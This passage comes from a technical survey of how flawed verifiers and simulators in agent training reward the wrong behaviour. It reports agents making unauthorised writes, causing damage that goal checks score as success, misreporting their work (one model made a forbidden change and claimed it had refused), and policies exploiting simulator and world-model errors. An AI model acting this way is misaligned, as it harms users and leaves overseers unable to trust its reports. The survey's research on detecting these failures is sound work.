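The reward is therefore the same for both runs, but duplicates can still become more frequent. Under the natural policy gradient update given earlier, the probabilities of two options with the same reward grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant as both replace failures. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds in 20% of its runs and one success in ten includes a duplicate, so that it sends duplicates in 2% of all runs. If training raises its success rate to 90% and the ratio holds, it will send duplicates in 9% of runs.

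The reward also stops being neutral when the agent doesn't know whether a call succeeded. Suppose a call to send a payment request times out, and half of all such calls go through anyway. An agent that gives up completes the task half the time. An agent that resends the request always passes the original tests but creates a duplicate half the time. Checking for an existing request first would also pass every time and create no duplicates, but it takes an extra call. The original tests therefore reward resending more than giving up, and any penalty for length makes resending score higher than checking first. With the count assertion, an agent that resends without checking passes only half the time.

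Agents sometimes repeat this call in unedited runs. Among AppWorld's released baseline runs from 2024, Abrich found 249 that create a payment request. In 29 of them, the agent makes the call twice with the same content, and in 6 of those the database ends up with two identical requests. None of these repeats earned an undeserved pass, because all 29 runs failed, 20 of them only on checks unrelated to the number of requests. The runs come from the test splits, so they don't show how often agents repeat the call on training tasks.

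### Duplicates after an uncertain outcome

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies the timeout case directly. Its sandbox, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, mail and software deployment. LIMBO injects faults into chosen calls and grades each run using a ledger of every effect the services carried out. The study covers 25,930 runs and nine models.

In the simplest fault, a service did the work but its reply never arrived. The six strongest models created duplicates in only 0.5% of these runs, because they checked the records before sending the request again. They created duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was slow and took effect 90 seconds later. The models typically checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then both took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs ended with duplicates. The agent receives an ordinary success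 message in this case, so it has no reason to check anything.

More careful checking cannot solve the slow-request case in general. After a timeout, an agent that finds no record of its request cannot tell whether the request is lost or still on its way. Li proves that if an agent always completes the task within some time $T$ when the request is lost, it will always create a duplicate when the request is delayed by more than $T$ plus the lag in the records. Waiting lets the agent avoid a duplicate only if it knows the longest possible delay. The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. When Li offered such keys on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

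Double delivery limits what a better reward can achieve, because a count assertion would penalise the resulting duplicate even though the agent made a single correct call. The penalty can teach the policy to attach idempotency keys if the service accepts them, but otherwise it is noise in the training signal for that call.

Li injected the faults deliberately, so these percentages describe behaviour after a fault and don't measure how often faults occur in use. They may also make the models look better than they are, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%.

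### Writes that nobody authorised

An agent can also make unrequested changes when every tool works normally. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a list of authorised writes. A program replays the agent's successful writes on the initial state and checks whether the goal was met. It separately compares the writes with the list, allowing only minor bookkeeping as an exception, such as marking an answered email as read. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then commented on a linked internal ticket that the user had not mentioned.

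Across 2,211 runs, one for each pairing of model and task, 15.2% included an unauthorised write. Among runs that met the goal, the share was 12.8%, but this includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask a question and the goal counts as met whatever it does. Without those tasks, the share is 4.1%, or 60 of 1,477 successful runs. This is the better estimate of how often a reward based on the goal would give full marks to a run with an unauthorised write.

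What a user has authorised is also partly a matter of opinion. Three people independently judged 106 of the writes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program in 72 cases.

A reward that checks only the goal can also discourage caution. In a follow-up on 115 tasks, GPT-5.4 was prompted to ask for confirmation before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user had not named. The share of runs with unauthorised writes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share that met the goal also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. A goal-only reward would therefore train the model not to ask. If the reward included a fixed penalty for each run with an unauthorised write, the penalty would have to be about 1.3 times the reward for meeting the goal before the cautious behaviour scored higher.

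### Damage that a goal check scores as success

In a third benchmark, which damage goes unpenalized depends on which database column the verifier checks. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company database with hand-written checks for success. Each of the 2,128 runs started from a fresh copy of the database. Khurdi's software compared the full final state with the starting state and counted as damage any change outside the task's scope that Khurdi classed as irreversible.

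In the main task, a planned change to a computer system needs approval from a review board, and the agent should stop and wait for it. The benchmark checks whether a related incident is open again and whether the change still has the status "implement". The three models that Khurdi had reserved for the final test produced 20 damaging runs on this task. In 18 of them, the agent left the status alone and edited something else, such as the description, the implementation plan or a note on the incident. The benchmark scored all 18 as successes.

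Over all seven models that Khurdi reports for this task, the share falls to 19 of 39. The difference comes from whether the models changed the status column. In the full set of released results, the benchmark passed all 21 damaging runs that left the status alone and failed all 37 that changed it. A policy trained on this verdict would learn to leave the status column alone but would learn nothing about the text fields beside it.

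"Damage" is a strong word for some of these edits. Khurdi acknowledges that the tool for editing a change is reversible, but calls the act irreversible because nobody can restore an approval that the agent never obtained. That argument applies better to an agent that pushes the change through than to one that rewrites its description. The harm was clearer in other tasks. In one run, a Mistral model reassigned 189 support cases unrelated to the request.

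No model caused damage in every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16, and on the approval task gpt-oss-120b caused damage in 12 of 32 runs. A single test run could easily miss behaviour this infrequent, but at a rate of 12 in 32, about 98% of training groups of eight runs would include at least one damaging run, and the verifier would reward most of the damaging runs. But Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

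### Reading the transcript or the state

Many verifiers for open-ended tasks are language models that read a transcript of the run. The agent's account in that transcript does not reliably report side effects. Of the 1,279 runs in Li's main experiment that created a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%. On the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change and said it had refused in 12 of 16 runs. Khurdi argues that a judge reading the transcript would score those runs as safe refusals. This is true of a judge that relies on the final message, but a full transcript also contains the tool calls that made the change. The false refusals also came mostly from Llama, as only one of the 16 damaging runs by gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2 included one.

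*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence using the same judge model and definitions of harm. One judge read the task, all the tool calls and the agent's final message. The other inspected the environment with read-only tools and did not see the transcript. The table shows which judge detected each of 127 confirmed harms.

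| Environment | Both | State only | Transcript only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop tasks (OS-Harm) | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state judge found 99 of the harms and the transcript judge 76. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript shows only that a card was written, but the stored profile shows that the user's card is gone. When an agent deleted some documents in another case, the state judge could not distinguish them from files that had never existed, because it saw only the final state. Comparing the initial and final states would have shown the deletion. In most of the harms that only the transcript judge caught, the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but left the environment unchanged.

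Only the desktop tasks had enough harmless runs to measure false alarms properly. On these tasks, the state judge wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless runs and the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6. Youden's index, which measures verifier quality, is then about 0.48 for the state judge and 0.60 for the transcript judge. Flagging a run when either judge flags it would give an index between 0.54 and 0.61, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The combination catches more harm, but as a training reward it is not clearly better than the transcript judge alone on these tasks. The comparison may favour the transcript judge because the people who labelled these runs also worked from transcripts.

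On the desktop tasks, a judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harm than the state-only judge and made about half as many tool calls (12.6 against 24.1 per run). Wording may also sway a judge that reads transcripts. When Setia and colleagues added text to the task saying that the action was authorised, the transcript judge's detections fell from 4 of 6 to 1 of 6, while the state judge detected all 6 both times. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

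Most of the harms in this comparison were deliberate, such as stealing files or logging keystrokes, so the figures may not apply to an agent that makes an extra change while trying to help. The available evidence suggests that transcripts are also a poor way to catch those changes. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a test of judges on long computer tasks, in which the best judge for bad side effects correctly identified the mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 runs that had them.

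The choice also depends on which record the verifier reads. The program in *Task Success Is Not Enough* reads the agent's tool calls from the transcript, and it catches extra writes reliably because each successful call in that benchmark has exactly one known effect. It would miss a request that the network delivered twice, since the transcript would show one call when the service had carried out two. Comparing the start and end states would catch that duplicate but could miss a double charge that was later refunded. Li's ledger catches both because it records every effect when it happens and keeps the entry after the agent undoes it.

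## Errors in hand-built simulators

A verifier can compare every record at the start and end of a run and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the records describe the simulator, not the world. Suppose the reward function $r$ is exactly the one the designer intends. The designer wants a policy that earns a high expected $r$ under the world's transition function $T$, but training maximises expected $r$ under the simulator's transition function $\hat T$. Where the two functions differ, an action can lead to an excellent simulated state but a useless or harmful real one. A reward can catch some of these differences, but only when the error is visible in the records. For example, a check on total stock catches an item that the warehouse simulator counts twice.

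### Free energy and soft ground

Many of the best-known cases come from physics simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who used evolutionary algorithms to design virtual creatures, programs and machines. These algorithms score a population of candidates, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. As in reinforcement learning, the designer usually specifies what they want only through the score.

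In work published in 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures built from connected blocks. His simulator first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting errors are larger for faster movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. This violated conservation of energy, because a swimmer's mechanical energy should rise only by the work its muscles do.

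If a weight on a spring oscillates at $\omega$ radians per second and each simulation step lasts $h$ seconds, the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at every step, although the energy should stay constant. With $h = 0.01$, an oscillation at 1 radian per second gains 1% in energy each second, while one at 10 radians per second gains 170%.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the floor. This violated the invariant that two solid bodies cannot occupy the same space, and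 the corrective force added energy that had no physical source. The researchers changed the simulation by raising the minimum robot size, adjusting the time step and increasing damping at ground contact. A reward for distance would have measured the simulated state correctly, because the robots did cross the simulated floor.

A simulator error can hide a harm even when the reward accounts for it. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Low mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot improved the score. But the value for an enormous braking force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress and the controller got a perfect score.

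These exploits would have different consequences in the real world. A real robot that twitched its limbs would go nowhere, and its developers would notice, but a real brake that applied an enormous force could tear the aircraft apart. Errors are more dangerous when the action is possible in the real world but has a consequence that the simulator omits or miscalculates.

Repairing a simulator one exploit at a time can be slow. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, but the next result violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. This account is one of those that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits", so the collection is evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how often.

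Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a failure of abstraction, and that the bug is only one example. The designer of a traffic system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes or, more likely, might never have considered the question. Simulated software contains many such assumptions.

### What a tool's description promises

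In simulated software, the code behind each tool determines what an action does, as the physics engine does in a simulated physical world. An agent calls a tool to cancel a flight or buy mobile data, and a verifier then grades the result, assuming the tool worked correctly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this assumption for 34 tools that are supposed to change something. Nineteen came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and 7 from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated banking, travel and messaging. Another 5 came from MM-ToolSandbox, which combines images with tool use, and 3 from MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records.

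Each tool's code was compared with a contract, which lists the conditions that must hold before a call, the changes the call should make, the arguments that should affect the result, and the message that signals success. A contract can also include frame clauses, which state what must stay the same. A person or a language model reads the tool's documentation and other text about it, writes each clause as a small logical test, and quotes and cites the supporting passage if there is one. A program then confirms that the quoted words appear in the cited location.

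A checker tests a contract by starting a fresh environment, saving its state, calling the tool and saving the state again. MedAgentBench had no setup for this, so Bellibatlu and colleagues read its code by hand. They define six classes of defect.

| Class | Rule | Example in a released benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool signals success, but the promised change is absent | Writing to a patient's record (MedAgentBench) |
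| Unenforced precondition | A required condition is false, but the tool gives no error or changes the state anyway | Adding data to a suspended phone line (tau2-bench) |
| Ignored argument | The final state stays the same when an argument that should affect it changes | The end time of a car rental (AgentDojo) |
| Partial effect | One call makes some of the promised changes but not others | Cancelling a flight without releasing its seats (tau2-bench) |
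| Invariant break | A rule of the environment is false after a permitted series of calls | None found |
| Reset leak | The state after a reset differs from the initial state | None found |

The audit confirmed seven tool defects and one evaluator fault, which is in MedAgentBench. The table lists four of the tool defects. Two of the other three are in AgentDojo. Its tool for scheduled payments can make a payment recurring but cannot turn that setting off, because the code treats "false" as if the caller had given no value. The tool reports an update even when the setting stays on. AgentDojo's tool for inviting someone to a Slack workspace never uses the invitee's email address. The last defect is in an MM-ToolSandbox payment tool, which drops the requested sort order.

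Some of these defects could mislead a verifier that relies on messages. The car rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking but repeats it in the success message. No AgentDojo task uses that tool, however, so the defect affects no current score. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose tau2-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of defects there, so the total can't be used to estimate how common such defects are.

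### Forty gigabytes for a suspended line

The tau2-bench tool `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its documentation, the tool checks that the line is active and that the customer owns it, and raises an error if either check fails. The contract encodes the first check as a test of the line's status before the call.

The checker searched the simulated database for a line that would fail this test and found L1009, a suspended line belonging to customer C1003. It then requested 40 GB on that line. The tool should have refused, but the line's purchased data rose from 0 to 40 GB, a draft bill for $80 appeared, and the tool reported success. The source code contains the status check only as a comment, which the program skips.

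This defect could affect many scores, because 1,135 of the 2,285 telecom tasks in the full released file have an evaluator that reads data the faulty tool can write. But no reference solution triggers it. In 1,120 tasks the reference solution calls `refuel_data`, always with the same request and on an active line.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore constructed runs that trigger the fault. In each of the 1,120 reference solutions, they inserted a call to suspend the line just before the purchase and another to reactivate it just afterwards. The evaluator gave all 1,120 runs full reward. When the researchers restored the missing check and replayed the same calls, the tool refused the purchase and the evaluator failed every run. In a second version, which left the line suspended, 312 runs passed with the faulty tool and none passed with the repaired one. The other 808 failed with both tools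 because the suspension broke a different requirement.

The figure of 1,120 counts the reference solutions that could be edited and isn't an estimate of how many tasks the defect affects in practice. An agent also has little reason to suspend a line before buying data for it. But suppose a new training task started with a suspended line and a customer who wanted more data, and its evaluator checked only the data balance. Reactivating the line before buying data would take two calls instead of one, so a step penalty would favour buying the data while the line is suspended, which the documentation forbids.

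The damage after training would depend on whether the phone company's real system enforces the check. If it does, the policy receives an error and the customer doesn't get the data. If not, the customer owes $80 for data on a suspended line.

Full-state comparison cannot detect a simulator error that both runs share, as the defect in flight cancellation shows. After a run, tau2-bench's airline evaluator computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole database, and compares it with the hash from the reference solution. This is a very strict check for unrequested changes, but the agent and the reference solution use the same faulty tool. If both book a flight and then cancel it, both leave the same seats unreleased, and the hashes match.

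As with `refuel_data`, no reference solution triggers the cancellation defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues added a booking and its cancellation to six airline solutions, but the evaluator marked these runs as failures whether or not the defect was repaired, because the extra booking alone made the database differ from the reference.

### Writes that never reach the record

MedAgentBench deliberately does not save agents' changes to its record server. *MedAgentBench* (2025) explains that the server takes around 90 seconds to start, so the benchmark sends it only read requests to avoid restarting it between tasks. When an agent submits a write, such as a medication order, the software checks that the request has a valid data format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully". *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) confirmed that the server held none of the 189 service requests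 that agents had submitted over 1,000 runs.

The grader cannot detect the missing record, because it looks for the success message in the transcript and then checks what the request contained. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 150 test actions rather than answers to questions. The grader judges 60 of these from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also reads live patient data but still judges the write from the transcript. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this an ungrounded oracle, an evaluator that decides whether the state changed without looking at the state.

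The published success rates on the action tasks (0% to 71.33% across 12 models) therefore measure whether an agent wrote the right request, which is still useful to know. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the benchmark this way, treating the requests as proposed orders rather than completed ones.

Training on the same verdicts would be riskier. A careful agent might read the patient's record after placing an order to confirm that the order arrived. In Li's experiments with lost replies, the strongest models avoided duplicate orders by checking in this way. In MedAgentBench, the agent would never find the order in the record, and the check would use up one of at most eight rounds per task. A reward based on the benchmark's verdicts would therefore never favour checking, and adding a step penalty would discourage it. This is an inference from the benchmark's design,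 not a result from a training experiment.

Clinical simulators can record the effects of an agent's actions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes one in which an agent's request creates an actual order in a persistent database. The drawback is that each task needs its own isolated server.

### Defects that the checker missed

Bellibatlu and colleagues found seven of the eight confirmed faults by reading the code and the eighth by scanning the source text. Running the tools confirmed several of these faults but discovered none of them.

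The checker was also tested on faults planted in real tools to measure how much it misses. It detected 11 and missed 33, while a few others crashed or gave no result. In 29 of the misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but none of the test calls made the altered code behave differently. The checker missed all eight planted invariant breaks because no test call reached the altered code. Testing an invariant therefore requires both writing it down and finding a series of calls that would break it.

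False alarms were less common. All 25 of the checker's flags on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like faults. In one, a tool call set a booking's baggage count to its existing value, and the checker wrongly reported that the tool had ignored the argument.

Later audits extended to all 25 AgentDojo tools that change stored data, and at least 5 of them differ from their descriptions. The checker found one of these mismatches, which was previously unknown, in a calendar tool. The tool's description says a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but both tools that list events still return it. Because the checker misses many faults, the true number may be well above 5.

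### Disclosed simplifications

Every simulator simplifies, so the audit needed a rule for separating reasonable simplifications from defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues hold that a simplification is "benign exactly when it is advertised", and the agent must be able to read the disclosure. For example, tau2-bench doesn't release the seats when it cancels a flight. It writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log, but the agent never sees that log, so the audit counts the omission as a defect. Maintainers can therefore fix a defect by correcting either the code or the description.

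The rule makes sense for measurement, because an agent can act only on what it can read, and a test that misleads the agent measures something other than its skill. Bellibatlu and colleagues limit the rule to this purpose, and it would not be enough to make training safe. Suppose the maintainers of tau2-bench repaired `refuel_data` by deleting the sentence about active lines. The description would then match the code, and an agent that bought data for a suspended line would break no stated rule, but a policy trained there could still learn to buy data for suspended lines. In the warehouse, a notice that goods never break would make fast handling a fair way to pass a test, but training would still favour it.

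A policy might learn to handle goods fast only when it sees the notice. But if the notice appears in every run, fast handling always gets more reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to act differently without the notice. Runs in a second simulator that models breakage could teach the difference, but a designer who had that simulator would have less need for the first.

Disclosing a simplification still helps the people who choose the training environment, because they can remove tasks that depend on it or limit the speed of the gripper. For them, a comment in the code is as useful as a notice to the agent. A simplification matters for training only if it changes which behaviour gets more reward. Dropping the end time of a car rental has no effect while no task uses the rental tool, but the missing status check could matter as soon as a task begins with a suspended line.

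### Generated websites

Developers can also have a language model write the simulator, which produces far more environments than anyone could audit by hand. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites this way, including shops, banks and health services, in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. Each site has explicit pages, links, a database and tasks, but a language model also proposes changes to the database while the site runs.

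Before any repairs, the sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and an automated search found a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The site listed the mouse at $24.99 but showed $34.99 on the product page. The site had no working route to the cart, and its "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart. The task also required an order with the status "placed", but no button could set that status.

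Zhang and colleagues used ordinary programs and language models to find defects, repair them and recheck the affected parts. For each control that changes data, they also listed the preconditions and the fields it may read and write. The simulator rejects any change that breaks these limits or the rules of the database. After repair, the search could complete 94.8% of tasks. The repair process relied on such a search, so they also tested a sample with a separately written search program, which completed 92.9%. They replayed some tasks by hand and completed 91.7%.

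They then trained a small policy on the sites and tested it, without further training, on three existing benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed.

| Training condition | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward for completion only | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, with added reward for progress in the database | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

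Part of the total gain came from the additional reward, not the repairs. On WebArena, the difference between the first two rows is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

When Zhang and colleagues put defects back into repaired sites, the policy's success fell most when the defects made tasks impossible, as missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms did. Wrong or placeholder content was more common but often did little harm. Most of the damaging defects were of a different kind from the one in `refuel_data`, since an impossible task wastes training time and can penalise sensible actions but doesn't reward the policy for a false success.

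Removing the checks on database changes creates a problem closer to false rewards. Without them, the share of updates that broke a database rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the policy's success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. The search could still complete 93.9% of tasks, so its completion rate barely reflected the problem.

The search looks for one way to complete each task and doesn't test whether other ways should be possible. A missing precondition like the one in `refuel_data` only adds ways to succeed, so the task would still pass. The checks on database changes would stop the forbidden purchase only if the control's list of preconditions required an active line.

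## Errors in learned simulators

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings of past runs to predict what comes next. It has no code that a programmer could read to find an error, as they could with the missing status check in `refuel_data`. Its errors depend on what the recordings contained and on which states a policy later reaches.

### How a policy finds a model's errors

Training a world model reduces its average error over the recorded runs. If a robot's operators nearly always gripped a cup from above, the model has to predict that grip well, while errors about gripping it from the side barely affect the average. These errors do little harm as long as the policy behaves as the operators did. But training the policy inside the world model moves it towards movements with higher predicted reward. Some of these movements are better, and others only seem better because the model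 overestimates their reward.

Suppose a familiar grasp succeeds 60% of the time and the model predicts this correctly. Training also tries $n$ unfamiliar grasps, each of which really succeeds 40% of the time. The model's predictions for these are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected value of the highest prediction is

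$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat v_i\right] = v + \sigma m_n,$$

where $v$ is the true success rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Unfamiliar grasps tried | Expected highest prediction | True success rate | Chance that one looks better than the familiar grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
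| 1 | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 40% | 21% |
| 100 | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 40% | Over 99.9% |

With a hundred candidates, choosing the grasp with the highest predicted success usually means picking one that works 40% of the time over one that works 60% of the time, even though the model has no overall bias. If the standard deviation of its prediction errors were 5 points instead of 10, the chance of picking the worse grasp would fall from 90% to 0.3%.

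These figures are only illustrative, because reinforcement learning doesn't choose from a fixed list and a network tends to make similar errors on similar movements. But the algorithm does make high-scoring runs more frequent, whether their scores are accurate or inflated by a model error. A model's average error on recorded data therefore understates its error on the runs a policy produces after training in it.

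The problem is older than the current models. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture (1991) already combined real experience with experience generated by a learned model. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in the simulation but not in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber made such exploits harder by adding randomness to the model's predictions. Other researchers kept simulated runs short, retrained the model often, or penalised runs on which several models disagreed. Similar remedies have reappeared in recent work on robots.

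### Commands outside the recordings

Many recent world models for robots take a camera image and a series of motor commands and generate video of what the camera would record next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested how much accuracy such models lose on commands unlike those in their training data. They replayed 1,750 command sequences in RoboTwin, a hand-built physics simulator, and compared the results with the videos the models generated. Some sequences came from expert demonstrations. The others were slightly altered expert commands, expert commands replayed from a different starting state, commands from trained policies, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements.

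All six models trained on expert runs did worse on other commands. A combined measure of position and rotation error for the robot's grippers rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visibly defective videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Other videos looked normal but showed a movement the commands would not have produced. Adding more varied commands to the training data improved both measures for all six models.

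Chen and colleagues also trained policies on runs generated by two of the models: an existing one trained on expert runs, and their own, which had more varied data and two additional training objectives. On a task of putting two pens in a holder, the initial policy succeeded in 72% of real trials. Training with the expert-only model lowered this to 64%, while training with the broader one raised it to 88%. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the drop is only two more failures and may be chance. But on each of four real tasks, the broader model gave the better final policy, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes.

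### False successes in robot videos

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning inside a video world model. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements. The world model generates the next few frames from those movements, the first frame of the run and the four latest frames. The policy then acts on the generated frames, and the cycle repeats. A separate classifier estimates the probability of success from the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 if that probability is at least 0.5.

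This loop involves no real objects. If the video shows the gripper lifting a cup that it would have missed in reality, the classifier correctly labels the cup in the video as lifted, and the policy receives a reward for a failed grasp.

The training data makes this error likely. Most robot datasets are intended for imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations, so they mainly show successes. When a gripper closes near a cup in these recordings, the cup almost always rises. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that the video model Cosmos-Predict 2 often showed success even when the commands would have made the robot narrowly miss the object.

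Contact between objects makes the error hard to remove. A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper holds a rounded cup, and a near miss looks almost the same as a grasp until the cup fails to rise. A model trained to reproduce images loses little accuracy if it gets the few pixels that differ wrong, although the result of the run depends on them.

Liu and colleagues therefore collected near misses, runs that fail narrowly, and trained their model on about 50 of these and about 50 successes per task. On two tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot manipulation, the generated videos then ended with the correct outcome in 92% and 90% of test runs, compared with 60% and 66% without the near misses. On a real task, leaving out the near misses reduced agreement from 90% to 54%.

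Agreement of 90% can still be too low when the policy is weak. Before reinforcement learning, the robot in this study placed a cup correctly in only 13.3% of real trials. If a world model showed every real success correctly but showed one in ten failures as a success, about 40% of the runs it rewarded would be failures. If these errors were random, Youden's index would be 0.9 and the errors would mostly just slow learning. They do more harm when they all come from one kind of movement, because the policy can learn to repeat it. This happened when the robot was trained to push a cube into a dustpan. The first world model was inaccurate about one way of approaching the cube, and the policy trained in it learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly.

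### Shorter runs, newer data and discounted rewards

Errors also accumulate within a run, because each generated frame becomes part of the input for later ones. In WoVR's model, a standard measure of visual difference from the true video is nearly twice as high in 512-frame runs as in 128-frame runs. WoVR therefore starts some simulated runs from recorded frames taken shortly before the point where the original policy usually fails, so the model has to predict only the decisive part of the task.

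They also refresh the world model once during training. For each group of LIBERO tasks, they first train the model on 1,500 runs of the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then record 1,000 runs of the improved policy and train the model further on those. Before the refresh, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards the two agreed more closely.

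World-VLA-Loop uses a similar refresh, but each round of reinforcement learning restarts from the original policy, so the second policy cannot carry over bad behavior learned by the first. HaWMPO, described below, lowers the reward for doubtful predictions and leaves the world model unchanged. The table gives success rates with and without each change.

| System | Change | Test | Without | With |
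|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Starting some runs near the critical point | LIBERO, two groups of tasks | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| WoVR | Taking 1,000 of the 2,500 training runs from the improved policy | LIBERO, two groups of tasks | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| World-VLA-Loop | Refreshing the model | Placing a real cup | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| World-VLA-Loop | Refreshing the model | Pushing a real cube | 40.0% | 53.3% |
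| HaWMPO | Lowering doubtful rewards | LIBERO, three groups of tasks | 60.9% | 63.7% |

WoVR provides the best evidence for refreshing, because it separates the effect of newer data from that of more data. With only the first 1,500 runs, the policy reached 75.8%. Adding 1,000 runs of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. World-VLA-Loop has no such control, and its gains of four more successes in 30 trials on each task could be chance, but its refresh did correct the cube-pushing exploit.

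Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to give each generated clip a doubt score $H$ between 0 and 1. To make training examples, they generate clips from recorded commands and measure how far each clip departs from the real recording in appearance, depth and motion, along with its image quality. During reinforcement learning, when no recording exists for comparison, the network estimates the score, and the reward becomes

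$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The doubt score agreed well with human judgement on 50 LIBERO clips, 18 of which people had marked as wrong. In 94% of pairs of one wrong and one correct clip, the wrong clip received the higher score. When Chen and colleagues used poor image quality alone as the sign of doubt, the figure was 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the wrong clips in this small sample tended to look better than the correct ones.

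The effect on the policy was less consistent. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the success rate rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on the third. A stronger penalty of $\alpha = 1$ gave 66.2% on the third group, though this was the best of several settings tried on the same tasks. In real trials with a humanoid robot, the policy succeeded 32 times in 40, compared with 29 for a version of WoVR and 27 for the original policy.

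Part of the difficulty may arise because all three systems use GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven runs in a group of eight fail and the eighth is a false success with a doubt score of 0.8, the penalty with $\alpha = 0.3$ lowers the eighth run's reward from 1 to 0.76. But the spread shrinks in proportion, so under the paper's formula the run receives a score of about 2.47 either way. The penalty makes a difference only when the group also contains successes with lower doubt scores, and even then a false success nearly always ranks above a run marked as a failure, which earns 0.

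An imperfect world model can still be useful. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, using 2,500 runs per group recorded in LIBERO itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of runs reached 44.6%. On a real Franka robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. These experiments measured whether the robot completed its task, so a robot that put a banana on a plate but knocked over a glass on the way would count as successful.

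### Language models as simulators

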